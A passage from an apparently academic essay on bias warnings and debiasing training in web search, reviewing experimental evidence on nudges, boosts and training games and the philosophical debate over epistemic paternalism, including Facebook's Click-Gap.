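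Boosts also need the person's cooperation. A lesson can't teach the woman anything unless she takes part, whereas hiding a result can change what she reads even if she ignores the warning on it. Nudges and boosts also differ in who chooses the goal. The designer of a nudge picks the behaviour to encourage, such as opening more articles in favour of homework, and hopes that users would want this too. Someone who has learned a skill decides for herself when to use it, and may decide that homework isn't worth the trouble.

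Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff conclude that boosts respect autonomy better. Nobody can cooperate with an intervention they don't know about, so a boost has to be visible, and people who choose to take part are exercising their own judgement. (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that a compulsory lesson, as at school, would curtail autonomy.)

This is a good argument against defaults and other nudges that rely on inertia. It is much weaker against warnings, which people can also see and choose to ignore. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff limit their main contrast to lasting boosts and nudges that don't educate. They think warnings and reminders largely overlap with short-term boosts, which improve performance only in the situation at hand. Rieger and colleagues, who designed the homework labels, call them nudges, but *Can You Tell Me?* lists them among boosts.

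Statistics illustrate the difference between short-term and lasting boosts. People reason better about medical tests when they read "10 out of 1,000" instead of a probability, but rewriting one leaflet helps only with that leaflet. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to teach people to convert probabilities into frequencies themselves, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that the skill had not declined after 15 weeks. Similarly, a lesson on availability bias could teach the woman to look for the base rate whenever a vivid story strikes her, instead of showing her the base rate for one question.

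The main objection to boosts is that they take time, effort and motivation, and so reach fewer people than defaults, which work even on people who do nothing. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that many boosts take only a few minutes or hours, but even one hour is a lot for someone who spends five minutes on a search.

Suppose a site has a million users, and a label that everyone sees changes what 1 per cent of them, or 10,000 people, read. A course that changes one in seven of those who finish it is far more effective per person, but if only 2 per cent of users finish, it changes about 2,900 people. The course could still do more good, because those people may keep the skill for years and use it elsewhere.

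### Why a warning alone may not be enough

For decades, psychologists have tried to train people out of their biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) based its training on four strategies that Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982. The table applies them to the woman's search.

| Strategy | What the woman would get |
|---|---|
| Warning | A notice that people tend to favour sources that agree with them |
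| Direction of the bias | An explanation that she will probably judge articles in favour of homework too harshly |
| Feedback | A record showing that ten of the last twelve articles she opened opposed homework |
| Extended training | Repeated practice with feedback, coaching and ways to correct the bias |

The homework label combines a warning with a hint about direction, and Balancer's tightrope walker is a form of feedback.

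A warning alone is probably the weakest of the four, because the woman can accept the notice and still not know whether she is biased about homework, how badly, or what to do about it. If she tries to correct for it, she may do too little or too much.

She may also assume that the notice applies to other people. Psychologists call the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself the bias blind spot. She could learn about confirmation bias and use it mainly to explain why her relative disagrees with her about homework. Feedback is harder to dismiss because it concerns what she herself did.

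### Training with a game or a video

Morewedge and colleagues compared a computer game that used all four strategies with a video that gave no feedback. In their first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh completed the training and the tests given that day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to play the game for about an hour or watch the video for half an hour. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that revealed their biases. After each level they got explanations, a personal score and practice questions. The video defined the same biases, showed actors committing them and suggested ways to avoid them.

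Everyone took tests of three biases before the training and straight afterwards, and the 196 people who returned eight weeks later took them again. One of the biases was the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. In the table, a higher effect size means a larger drop in bias.

| | Game, same day | Game, eight weeks | Video, same day | Video, eight weeks |
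|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The game did better than the video on every bias, both times. But people who watched the video learned more about the biases. On a 100-point test of recognising biases and telling them apart, their average score rose from 35 to 69 on the day, while the players' average rose from 36 to 59. Being able to name a bias is evidently different from being able to avoid it, so a warning that only names one may not be enough.

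The game's advantage may not come from feedback alone, since the game took twice as long as the video and also taught some logic and hypothesis testing. The advantage was less clear in a second experiment on three other biases, where the overall difference between game and video was no longer quite significant after 12 weeks (p = .057).

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement in the table could come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on kinds of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered as on those it had. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalises, but practice at the tests could produce the same pattern. Practice would not explain why the game beat the video, because both groups took the same tests.

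### Does the training work when nobody mentions bias?

A common objection is that training works only while something reminds people to use it. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this by using the same game with business students in Paris. In one of their ordinary classes, the students decided whether a racing team should compete or withdraw, a problem modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The payoffs made racing attractive, but anyone who compared two graphs carefully could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the game.

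Racing was the inferior choice, and 58.8 per cent of the 182 students who had already played still made it, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 who hadn't. The published article describes trained students as 29 per cent less likely to make the inferior choice, but these figures give a reduction of 19 per cent (13.4 ÷ 72.2), which is also the figure on the journal's web page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Training seems to have changed the decision of about 13 students in 100, though anything from 2 to 24 is plausible.

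The trained students also gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but they did not give significantly more arguments against it. They scored lower on a test of the bias blind spot too.

This was not a randomised trial. Students chose their own session dates, and those whose session fell after the class served as the comparison group. Keener students may have chosen earlier dates, and the trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and still found an effect. They also looked only at the 94 students who played within three days of the class, before or after, and found a larger gap, 48 per cent against 73. Selection therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

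The possibility that the game simply made people cautious is harder to rule out, because the cautious choice in this case was also the right one. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result, but someone can be very confident in a cautious decision. A second case in which the team ought to race would show whether the game had simply made people cautious.

### The wider evidence on training

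Results from most training are more modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that measured how often students committed a bias, the pooled average effect was *g* = 0.26, meaning trained students did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The average trained student avoided bias better than about 60 per cent of untrained students, where no effect would be 50 per cent. The plausible range for *g* is 0.14 to 0.39, which corresponds to between 56 and 65 per cent.

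If this gain is real, it is small but useful for a classroom exercise. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and saw some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. They are also unsure whether the students reasoned any better outside the classroom. The much larger numbers for the Pittsburgh game can't be compared with this average, because they measure how much the same people changed rather than how they differed from people without training.

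A whole semester of teaching may achieve more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 American undergraduates, 113 in critical thinking classes and 284 in other philosophy classes. They tested several errors, including honouring sunk costs, or sticking with a plan because of money or effort already spent. Students rated how good a reason past spending was, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). The average in the critical thinking classes fell from 5.4 to 1.4 over the semester, while in the other classes it stayed at about 5.5. The critical thinking students also improved greatly on three other errors, including inferring causes from correlations. They did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, but most students had avoided it from the start.

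Students had chosen their own classes, so this wasn't a randomised trial either. But the two groups began with almost the same scores, and a difference in the kind of student seems unlikely to explain such a change in one semester. The evidence that the benefits last is weaker. After 16 months, only 94 students answered a new set of questions, 28 of them from the critical thinking classes. Those 28 still did much better than the others, but the test had only one question per error, in the format they had practised, and one of the researchers had been their teacher. Bishop and colleagues did not test confirmation bias, and they call a semester-long class an expensive intervention.

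In their method, the teacher first got students to commit to a rule in an easy case, such as someone who may pick one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and keeps it without looking in the others. For the rest of the semester, students met harder cases and had to spot for themselves that the same rule applied. Bishop and colleagues suspect that people often know the right rule but fail to recognise when they need it. If so, a digital tool could help even trained people by warning them when a rule applies.

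### Teaching people while they search

In *Searching for the Whole Truth*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2023) proposed building a boost into the search itself by increasing users' intellectual humility, the recognition that their beliefs may be wrong and their knowledge is limited. A label on a result affects only what a user clicks on, but a user who felt humbler before searching might also write a fairer query and judge the articles more fairly. She would still choose for herself what to read.

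Bredius (2023), in *Boosting Intellectual Humility to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search*, tested the idea in two randomised experiments. Some participants read a short text about the benefits of intellectual humility, some filled in a questionnaire that made them think about their own, and some did both. All three versions increased people's humility in the first experiment, but none significantly changed how people searched in the second. Perhaps a brief increase in humility is too weak to change a habit. Some of the increase may also not have been real, since people who have just read that humility is good have a reason to describe themselves as humble.

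Search tips are more concrete. One common tip is to read laterally, which means leaving a page to check its claims and source elsewhere. *Can You Tell Me?* cites work by Panizza and colleagues as evidence that such tips are an effective boost.

*Can You Tell Me?* describes a more ambitious attempt, a chatbot that coaches people in evaluating information and refuses to answer their question. In a randomised trial, 261 people researched one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group had ordinary search results. For the second, the researchers added a deliberately wrong AI summary at the top of the page. The third had the wrong summary and the chatbot.

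| | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Wrong summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Wrong summary and chatbot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

Chatbot users who saw the wrong summary did 14 points worse than people with ordinary results. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have helped people resist the summary, because this difference was not significant. But the p-value was .043, which missed significance only because the threshold was .0125. The fairer comparison is with people who saw the same wrong summary without a chatbot. The chatbot users did 9 points better than that group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

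Talking to the chatbot seems to have used up the time or patience people needed to check sources. Conversations averaged about three minutes, in a study that the researchers had expected to take seven, and most of the chatbot's users then opened no results. Some said it had made them think, but others just wanted an answer. One complained, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The chatbot also couldn't see what people searched for or clicked on, so it couldn't give them the feedback that seems to have helped players of the game.

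The trial couldn't show whether the chatbot works as a boost, because participants had the chatbot throughout the single session. Even if it slows people down at first, it may be worth using if they later search better without it. To find out, researchers would have to take the chatbot away and test people again.

### When to teach, when to warn, and when to stop

A warning is better when users cannot see the problem. Training would not tell the woman that a search engine had moved one side's articles to the top of the page, but a banner could. A warning also makes sense for a decision she will face only once, when a lesson would not be worth the time. Teaching suits people who often research disputed questions and are willing to practise, such as students or journalists. It can also help them when they have no tool to warn them, such as during an argument at dinner.

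A warning could also teach and then fade. For the first few searches, the woman might see a label with an explanation and a specific task, such as opening the strongest article on the other side. Later, the tool could ask her to guess what share of her recent reading agreed with her, then show her the real figure. After several close guesses in a row, it would ask only occasionally. This would test whether she knew what she had been reading, not whether it was balanced, so she could still decide to read mostly one side. The tool would have to keep a long record of her reading, which she should be able to refuse.

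None of these trials tested such a design, but a test would be fairly simple. For a month, one group would see labels on every search, another would see labels that faded, and a third would see none. The researchers would then remove all the labels and track what people read over the following month. If the fading labels had taught a skill, that group would keep reading more widely than the other two. The experiment could also show whether constant labels make people less likely to check for themselves than if they had never seen one.

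## Is warning someone about bias a form of paternalism?

People who sign up for a course on bias have asked for help with their reasoning, but the woman looking up homework has not. A company that warns her about her reasoning for her own good may therefore be acting paternalistically. Paternalism roughly means limiting people's freedom without their consent in order to benefit them. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) gives the example of a law that makes drivers wear seat belts, which is paternalistic if its only purpose is to protect those drivers. Epistemic paternalism aims more narrowly to improve what people believe or understand.

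### From jurors to everyone

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in a 1991 paper. His main example was the American courtroom, where a judge may keep relevant facts from the jury, such as the defendant's past crimes, because jurors are likely to read too much into them. In a passage that Pritchard quotes, Goldman says such rules protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys away from children. He found similar practices in school curricula and in the regulation of advertising. Goldman and Pritchard both point out, though, that the defendant gains most from the jury rule.

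In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends the practice on the grounds that we overestimate our own reasoning, so we see why other people should take advice or use reasoning aids, but not why we should. If so, the people who most need a bias checker may be the least likely to install one, and offering it to them isn't enough. This is a serious argument, but it also applies to designers, who may be overconfident themselves if they are sure that other people need correcting.

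In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock adopts Ahlstrom-Vij's definition of epistemic paternalism. On this definition, a practice is paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant at least partly to make them epistemically better off. That usually means giving them more true beliefs and fewer false ones, or a better understanding.

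Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, shows how hard it is to define epistemic paternalism. Goldman concentrated on withholding evidence, but people can also interfere with an inquiry by adding evidence, for example by telling a patient a test result she asked not to hear. A teacher can interfere by praising simple theories without mentioning that a good theory should also explain a lot, and a doctor can interfere by choosing which treatment to describe first. These cases are relevant to warning labels because the labels don't withhold evidence either.

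Jackson also argues that consulting people is not enough to avoid paternalism. If a website asks the woman whether she wants warnings and shows them after she says no, the company has consulted her but overridden her answer. The condition for paternalism should therefore be that she has not consented. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains this condition in much the same way, with the example of a school that sets its curriculum without seeking the students' prior approval.

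Even with these changes, the definition covers too much. Someone who writes a book on the philosophy of mind changes what students believe, for their benefit, though the students never agreed to the book being written. But writing a book isn't paternalistic, and telling a neighbour more about your day than he wanted to know probably isn't either. Jackson therefore suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant, though she admits this is still imprecise. Much of the disagreement about bias warnings is about whether a sentence on a screen counts as significant interference.

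### Four designs

Suppose a designer wants to improve users' beliefs. The table applies Jackson's version of the other two conditions to four tools the designer could build.

| Design | Significant interference? | Without consent? | Paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias checker the user installs | Probably not | No | No |
| Warning on by default, with an off switch | Disputed | Disputed | Mildly, if at all |
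| Warning that cannot be turned off | Disputed | Yes, for anyone who objects | Probably, for those who object |
| Silent change of ranking | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Someone who installs a bias checker has agreed to its warnings, including the ones that annoy her. But if she installed it for help with political news and an update makes it comment on her searches about her child's health, her original consent may not cover the new comments. If a school installs the checker on her laptop, that doesn't count as her consent.

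When a warning is on by default, nobody asks the user before she sees the first one. A defender could say that she consents by leaving it on once she has noticed that she can turn it off. A critic could reply that people often leave defaults alone out of inertia. It also matters whether the off switch is next to the warning or three menus away. The designer could settle most of this by asking her, the first time, whether she wants such warnings.

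If a user doesn't want the warning and cannot turn it off, she clearly hasn't consented to it. It is harder to say whether the warning interferes significantly. Bullock counts unwanted information as a possible interference, and mentions smokers who would rather not see the health warnings on cigarette packets. One label is a small imposition, but a label on every search for years is a bigger one, especially for someone who has already considered the warning and disagreed with it.

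A silent change of ranking meets the conditions most clearly, because the woman can't consent to something she doesn't know about. Like everyone who uses a search engine, she accepted some ranking, but she accepted one based on relevance, not one designed to correct her. The change removes nothing from the page, but the experiments before the British election showed how strongly the order of results can affect people's opinions. She would probably complain more about the permanent label, simply because she can see it.

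The design of a warning doesn't show the designer's aim. A company that adds a warning only to satisfy a regulator isn't being paternalistic by this definition, even though users see the same warning. Jackson points out that most real motives are mixed. Judges care about what jurors believe mainly because they want to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and schools teach children about drugs largely to stop them from taking any. Epistemic paternalism hardly ever happens if it requires a purely epistemic motive, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary paternalism if mixed motives count.

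### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock raises a similar problem about how to justify the practice. Her argument goes as follows:

1. Anyone who interferes with people to improve their beliefs must explain why better beliefs are valuable.
2. They are valuable either because they improve people's wellbeing or in themselves.
3. If they matter because of wellbeing, epistemic paternalism is one kind of ordinary paternalism and needs the same defence. It also has to allow making people's beliefs worse when that would improve their lives.
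4. If they matter in themselves, their value has to outweigh a person's claim to decide whether anyone interferes with her, and it is unclear how it could.
5. So epistemic paternalism is either nothing distinctive or hard to justify.

Suppose the woman is choosing a school for her daughter, and a warning helps her choose well. Her better-founded beliefs then matter because they improve her family's life. But false beliefs can also improve people's lives. Exaggerating the dangers of drugs might keep some people away from them, and a placebo may relieve a patient's pain only if the doctor misleads her about it. A bias such as an inflated opinion of oneself may also protect against depression, and is associated with success. A designer who cares only about wellbeing would sometimes have a reason to leave such a bias alone, or even encourage it.

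The designer can't avoid the problem by saying that interference is justified only when it improves beliefs. Bullock compares this position to a "dental health" paternalism that allows interference for the sake of people's teeth but for no other reason. If teeth matter because they contribute to wellbeing, ignoring everything else that contributes to it is arbitrary.

Bullock tests whether knowledge alone could justify interference by imagining someone who plays lectures on quantum mechanics to you while you sleep. You have no interest in the subject and the knowledge will never affect your life, but you wake up knowing more. Most people would think this was wrong. Bullock says you could rightly complain even if you had wanted to learn the subject.

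Ahlstrom-Vij tries to avoid weighing knowledge against other goods by requiring that the non-epistemic reasons either favour the interference or are neutral. Bullock replies that there is always a reason against it, namely the person's claim to decide for herself, which Bullock calls personal sovereignty. (This differs from relying on nobody else for knowledge, which is neither possible nor attractive.) She also thinks the requirement is too strict. In one of her cases, a pregnant woman fears her child will have Tay-Sachs disease but has decided not to hear her test result. Her doctor knows she doesn't carry the trait, so the child is not at risk. Telling her would go against her wishes, but Bullock thinks the benefits most likely outweigh the harm. We therefore can't avoid weighing one good against another.

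A designer could accept that epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and give up the claim to a special justification. A warning doesn't need one if it makes people's lives better overall. The designer would have to show that it does, but the experiments on bias warnings measured clicks, opinions and judgements rather than wellbeing. Accepting this side of the dilemma need not commit the designer to lying whenever a lie would help people, because there are other objections to lying, such as the loss of trust when people find out.

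One could also defend the intrinsic value of knowledge by pointing out that the sleeping case is extreme. Jackson agrees with Bullock about the lectures, but thinks it much less clear that giving someone a book on quantum mechanics would be wrong. Bullock might answer that a book interferes too little to count as paternalism. Either way, a visible label is more like the book than the lecture, because the woman is awake, can ignore the label, and has shown an interest in the subject by searching for it. The silent ranking has more in common with the lecture.

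Whether the label is justified also depends on how much good it does. Daniella Meehan, whose argument Fratantonio discusses in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, thinks nudges only hide intellectual vices such as dogmatism. The dogmatism returns when the nudge stops, just as a vase is still fragile when the bubble wrap comes off. Meehan adds that nudges make people intellectually lazy. Fratantonio replies that these complaints are in tension, because if nudges can't change people's dispositions, they can't make people lazier either. If they can change dispositions for the worse, they might also change them for the better, though experiments are needed to show whether they do.

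### Epistemic bubbles and Click-Gap

These arguments assume that the person's inquiry was going reasonably well before anyone interfered. In *Epistemic Paternalism Online*, Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020) argue that the online environment already damages people's inquiries, so platforms should often intervene. They rely on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of an epistemic bubble, a social structure, such as a personalised news feed, that leaves out relevant sources. In an echo chamber, people also learn to distrust the sources on the other side. If the woman's feed contains only posts from parents who hate homework, she is in a bubble, and a good article from the other side could change her mind. If those parents have convinced her that education researchers are corrupt, the same article probably won't help.

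Their main illustration is a Michigan resident who went to a public meeting in 2019, more than a month after the release of the Mueller Report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. She was surprised to hear that the report contained anything negative about President Trump. She found out only because her own congressman was then the one Republican in the House calling for impeachment. The story shows what it is like to be inside a bubble, but it doesn't show that a news feed created the bubble, since someone who watched only one television channel could have been just as surprised.

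Castro and colleagues judge an intervention by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject it, considering the harm it does, whether it respects people and how good the reasons for it are. They apply this test to Click-Gap, a change Facebook made to its news feed in April 2019 on the theory that a site popular only on Facebook is likely to be of low quality. Click-Gap compared the traffic a website received from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet. If a site got 90,000 visits a day from Facebook and 10,000 from everywhere else, posts linking to it would appear lower in people's feeds.

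Castro and colleagues argue that users have no good complaint about Facebook's campaign against fake news. Users could still post what they liked and follow whom they liked, and Facebook had been open about the campaign. Most people want accurate beliefs, so shielding them from misinformation helps them hold beliefs they would endorse on reflection. Publishers of fake news lose some of their audience but can still promote their ideas honestly. In the campaign's favor, Castro and colleagues cite the return of measles and the role of social media in spreading distrust of vaccines.

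This is a fairly strong case for reducing misinformation, but a weaker one for Click-Gap, which did not check whether anything was true. An honest local newsletter whose readers mostly come from Facebook would also have a large gap. Castro and colleagues mention that the sharing of fake news fell by roughly 75 per cent after an earlier policy, a 2016 ban on advertisements containing or promoting fake news, but this doesn't show that Click-Gap worked.

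It is also unclear whether Click-Gap bursts bubbles. A person in a bubble is missing sources, and moving bad articles down the page does not by itself supply them. The woman's feed could contain only accurate articles against homework and still be a bubble. A tool that suggests articles from the other side addresses this more directly, but the argument from misinformation no longer applies, because the homework label marks articles that agree with the reader, not articles that are false.

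Castro and colleagues call Click-Gap paternalistic even though they think it doesn't interfere with anyone's freedom or autonomy. They drop the requirement that paternalism involve interference because of cases like a mother who buys her son a smoke alarm, expecting that he would refuse if she asked. They define epistemic paternalism as acting just because one thinks it may improve someone's beliefs, regardless of what one thinks that person wants. All the designs in the table except the installed checker could easily qualify. But Castro and colleagues don't think that calling something paternalistic settles whether it is wrong.

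Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, replies that Click-Gap probably wasn't paternalistic even on that definition. Facebook is unlikely to have acted just to improve users' beliefs, since it also had its own interests, and its research suggested that users wanted the change. Donohue's main objection is that the definition is a bad guide to action. If a technology company's ethics committee wanted to avoid paternalism, the easiest way would be to stop caring about users and make the same change purely for profit. Castro and colleagues could answer that the committee doesn't need to avoid justified paternalism. Donohue then asks what we learn by calling such a change paternalistic.

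Donohue thinks we should ask whose decision it is. A mother can make her young son wear a coat in freezing weather, but it is odd for her to insist on a blue one when he prefers red, even if she believes blue is better for him, because the colour is normally his to choose. Donohue argues that the Facebook feed belongs partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society. About seven in ten American adults used Facebook in 2021, many had no other way to get some of what it offered, and users had helped to build it. Donohue concludes that users have no special complaint against Click-Gap, but do have a general one that the company gives them too little say over the feed.

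This approach explains why an off switch matters more for a bias warning than for Click-Gap. Donohue is sceptical of a strict right to opt out of changes such as Click-Gap, partly because opting out could stop them from slowing misinformation across a whole network. A woman who turns off warnings about her own reasoning mostly affects herself, and whether to receive them seems to be her decision, just as the colour of the coat is the boy's.

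Who intervenes also matters. Companies aren't responsible for their users in the way parents are for their children, and Donohue doubts that companies are entitled to be paternalistic at all. Croce writes in *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* that philosophers have done surprisingly little work on who may interfere with other people's inquiries. One of Croce's examples is a health department that requires clinicians to use prediction models so that they don't overestimate their own skill. The department is responsible for the care of patients, whereas a search company has no comparable responsibility for what adults think about homework.

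### If no design is neutral

A search company can reply that it cannot avoid influencing what its users believe. Thaler and Sunstein make this argument about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level, so it might as well be the healthy food. Jackson extends it to information. Evidence has to come in some order, and that order can affect people's conclusions, so one might as well choose the order that serves them best. She considers this the notable exception that Bullock overlooks, and one of the rare cases in which epistemic paternalism seems justified all things considered.

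The argument works against anyone who assumes that the existing ranking is neutral and that only changes to it need a defence. Donohue likewise denies that users are entitled to any version of the feed as a baseline. If a company has always ranked articles by clicks, leaving the ranking alone is also a decision, and it may be worse for the woman than mixing in articles from the other side.

But the argument covers only influences that nobody can avoid. A list of results must have something at the top, but a page doesn't need a message about the reader's biases, so the warning needs its own justification. Even with rankings, where any order affects what people read, a company can choose one without trying to change anyone's opinion. It could sort articles by date, shuffle them as in the homework experiment or let the user decide.

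A company that has to rank posts somehow still has to give good reasons for the ranking it chooses. For a week in 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on 689,003 users, filtering positive posts out of some people's feeds and negative posts out of others' to see whether emotions spread from person to person. Facebook has to select posts somehow, and any selection may affect people's moods, but Castro and colleagues still condemn the experiment because Facebook used people without their permission and had no weighty reason to do so. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, a blog post about a book by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, lists the inevitability of choice architecture among the "escape routes" that the book criticises paternalists for using.

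### Protecting other people

The reason for a warning may be to protect other people rather than the user. A law against drunk driving isn't paternalistic insofar as it protects other people on the road, and Goldman's jury rule is easiest to defend as a protection for defendants. Similarly, the best argument for Click-Gap is probably that false stories about vaccines can lead to illness in people who never read them. This argument doesn't require Facebook to know what is good for its users, or to claim that knowledge is valuable in itself.

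The argument that warnings protect other people supports some designs better than others. An accuracy prompt shown when someone is about to share a post protects everyone who might see it. A warning about what the woman reads in private protects others less directly, though her daughter may have to live with her conclusions. If she is a school board member about to vote on a homework policy for 400 children, those children have an interest in how she reached her view.

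But almost any belief could affect someone else, so a company could use this argument to justify correcting people about nearly everything. To limit it, we should ask how serious the harm is and how much the warning reduces it. The small, short-lived effect of the accuracy prompts on Facebook may justify a brief video, which takes little of each viewer's time, but it would not justify secretly rearranging what people read.

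## Does a bias warning give people reasons or bypass their reasoning?

A designer can have a good aim, such as protecting the children affected by a school board's vote, and still influence people in a way that treats them badly. The main objection to nudging concerns the means rather than the aim. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, discusses it at length, and it goes roughly as follows:

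1. Nudges work by bypassing people's capacity to deliberate.
2. Influence that bypasses this capacity fails to respect people's autonomy.
3. So nudges fail to respect people's autonomy.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Levy rejects the first but gives several reasons for taking the second seriously. We respect people as rational beings by offering them reasons. People are responsible for their actions only if they can respond to reasons, so bypassing that ability treats them as less than responsible. They also get better at weighing reasons by having to do it. These considerations count against bypassing deliberation, though a large enough benefit might outweigh them.

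The second premise needs an exception for people who have asked for the influence. Someone who knows that she reads whatever comes first might install a tool that shuffles her search results. The shuffling affects what she reads without her deliberating, but she chose it for her own reasons. When people haven't asked for the influence, the premise is plausible, so we have to ask whether a warning bypasses deliberation.

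A bias warning doesn't seem to bypass people's reasoning, because they have to read it. Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, thinks that most nudges bypass reasoning, but makes an exception for warnings, calorie labels and energy labels, which give people information to reflect on. He calls nudges that work only on automatic processes "brute" nudges. But a warning can also affect someone who hasn't absorbed its words, for example if a red triangle makes her scroll past. The first premise, that bias warnings bypass reasoning, may therefore be true of the triangle even if it is false of the wording.

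### Three definitions of a nudge

In 2013, the philosopher Yashar Saghai defined nudging someone towards an action as making that action more likely, mainly by triggering shallow cognitive processes, while leaving the person's options intact and the influence easy to resist. Shallow processes are quick, take little effort and don't involve full deliberation.

We can't adapt this to belief simply by replacing "action" with "belief". Piedrahita and Vermaire point out that a cafeteria that nudges you towards the vegetarian dish also makes you more likely to believe that you have taken it, but you believe this because you can see your plate. If we instead require the shallow processes to produce the belief directly, then even a friend who shows you his new phone is nudging you, because you believe what you see without deliberating.

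Grundmann defines nudging for beliefs. By triggering shallow processes, a brute nudge intentionally makes someone more likely to believe something, disbelieve it or suspend judgement. It must preserve "the represented facts" and the person's rational control, her ability to revise her view in light of further evidence. Preserving rational control distinguishes nudging from brainwashing.

The condition about facts is less clear. Piedrahita and Vermaire take it to mean that the person must have the same facts in mind as before. On this reading, showing someone a phone is not a nudge, but hardly anything else is either. A cinema that sells small popcorn for $4 and large for $7 can make the large look like good value by adding a medium for $6.50. This is a standard example of a nudge, but it gives customers a new fact, that there is a medium size. Grundmann could reply that only the relevant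 facts must stay the same, but which facts are relevant is a question about reasons rather than mental processes.

Piedrahita and Vermaire therefore define nudges on belief in terms of reasons. On their definition, you nudge someone towards a belief, or another attitude such as doubt, if and only if you make it more likely by changing her circumstances, you preserve her rational control over it, and the strength of any reasons you gave her does not explain the effect. A nudge can still supply some reason. If a politician hires a much-loved actor to read her campaign advertisement, his willingness to do it is weak evidence for her message. The advertisement is a nudge if it persuades viewers far more than that evidence warrants, perhaps because they find his voice comforting.

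| Definition | How a nudge works | Is showing someone a phone a nudge? | Is a warning a nudge if the user reads and weighs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saghai, adapted to belief | Mainly through shallow processes | Yes | No |
| Grundmann, brute nudges | Through shallow processes, with the represented facts unchanged | No, if the phone changes those facts | No |
| Piedrahita and Vermaire | Through something other than the force of reasons | No | No, if the reason it gives explains its effect |

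On the last view, a true and relevant warning gives the user a reason, and to that extent it is not a nudge. Its colour, its timing and the effort it imposes may still be nudges. Imagine a test in which 55 per cent of clicks go to attitude-confirming results without a warning, 50 per cent with a warning in plain grey text, and 38 per cent with the same words in a red box that covers the page for five seconds. The wording might explain the first five points of the drop, but it can't by itself explain the other 12. (Some of the 12 could still be rational. People might take red as a sign that the designer considers the problem serious, and more of them would read the sentence.)

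A click is an action, but Piedrahita and Vermaire suggest treating actions and beliefs alike. On their approach, an influence on action is a nudge if it moves people further than their practical reasons justify.

### Nudges to reason

Levy's answer to the first premise applies to more than warnings. He starts from experiments on correcting political myths. When a liberal news channel reported a liberal think tank's correction of a myth about President Obama's policies, conservatives' attitudes towards Obama became more negative. When the channel and the think tank were conservative, the correction worked. Other research found that when Republicans corrected myths about Obama's health reform, both liberals and conservatives took notice. A government could therefore get the truth across by choosing the right messenger. Levy calls this a nudge to reason, one that changes people's minds by making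 them more responsive to genuine evidence.

Levy argues that judging testimony by its source is part of reasoning. We can't check most of what other people tell us, so we consider whether they have been right before, whether they wish us well and whether they had a motive to say the opposite. For example, a politician who admits something that embarrasses her own party probably has strong evidence for it. This is his preferred reply to critics who say that evidence has the same weight whoever delivers it, so choosing the messenger exploits something other than reason. He could also reply that every report has some source and that audiences will react to that source anyway.

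Levy counts a mental process as part of reasoning if it reliably supports better deliberation. He concedes that some nudges would fail this test. Evolution may have given us mechanisms that raise many false alarms, because missing a danger used to do far more harm than fleeing from nothing. A nudge that exploited such a mechanism would bypass reasoning even if it happened to lead someone to the truth.

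The worry that corrections often backfire is weaker than it looked when Levy wrote, since Guess and Coppock found that people on both sides moved towards the evidence they read. But Levy's argument doesn't depend on backfire, which he treats in *Nudges to reason* (Levy, 2017), a reply to a critic, as only an illustration of a wider resistance to good evidence.

A warning that makes the woman ask whether she has been choosing sources to suit herself does well on Levy's test, because monitoring one's own thinking is surely part of reasoning. A flashing icon that works by alarming her is harder to defend. But even a prompt that uses this ability may not improve anyone's judgement, and experiments on bias prompts have so far found little gain in accuracy.

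Levy later made the bolder claim that nudges typically work by giving people reasons. In his view, a default is a kind of implicit testimony, because whoever set it seems to recommend it. Grundmann objects that people often keep a default out of inertia, whatever they think of the recommendation. He adds that people copy their peers, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and vote for the candidate they like when they can't tell who is best. He doesn't think any of this is a response to reasons.

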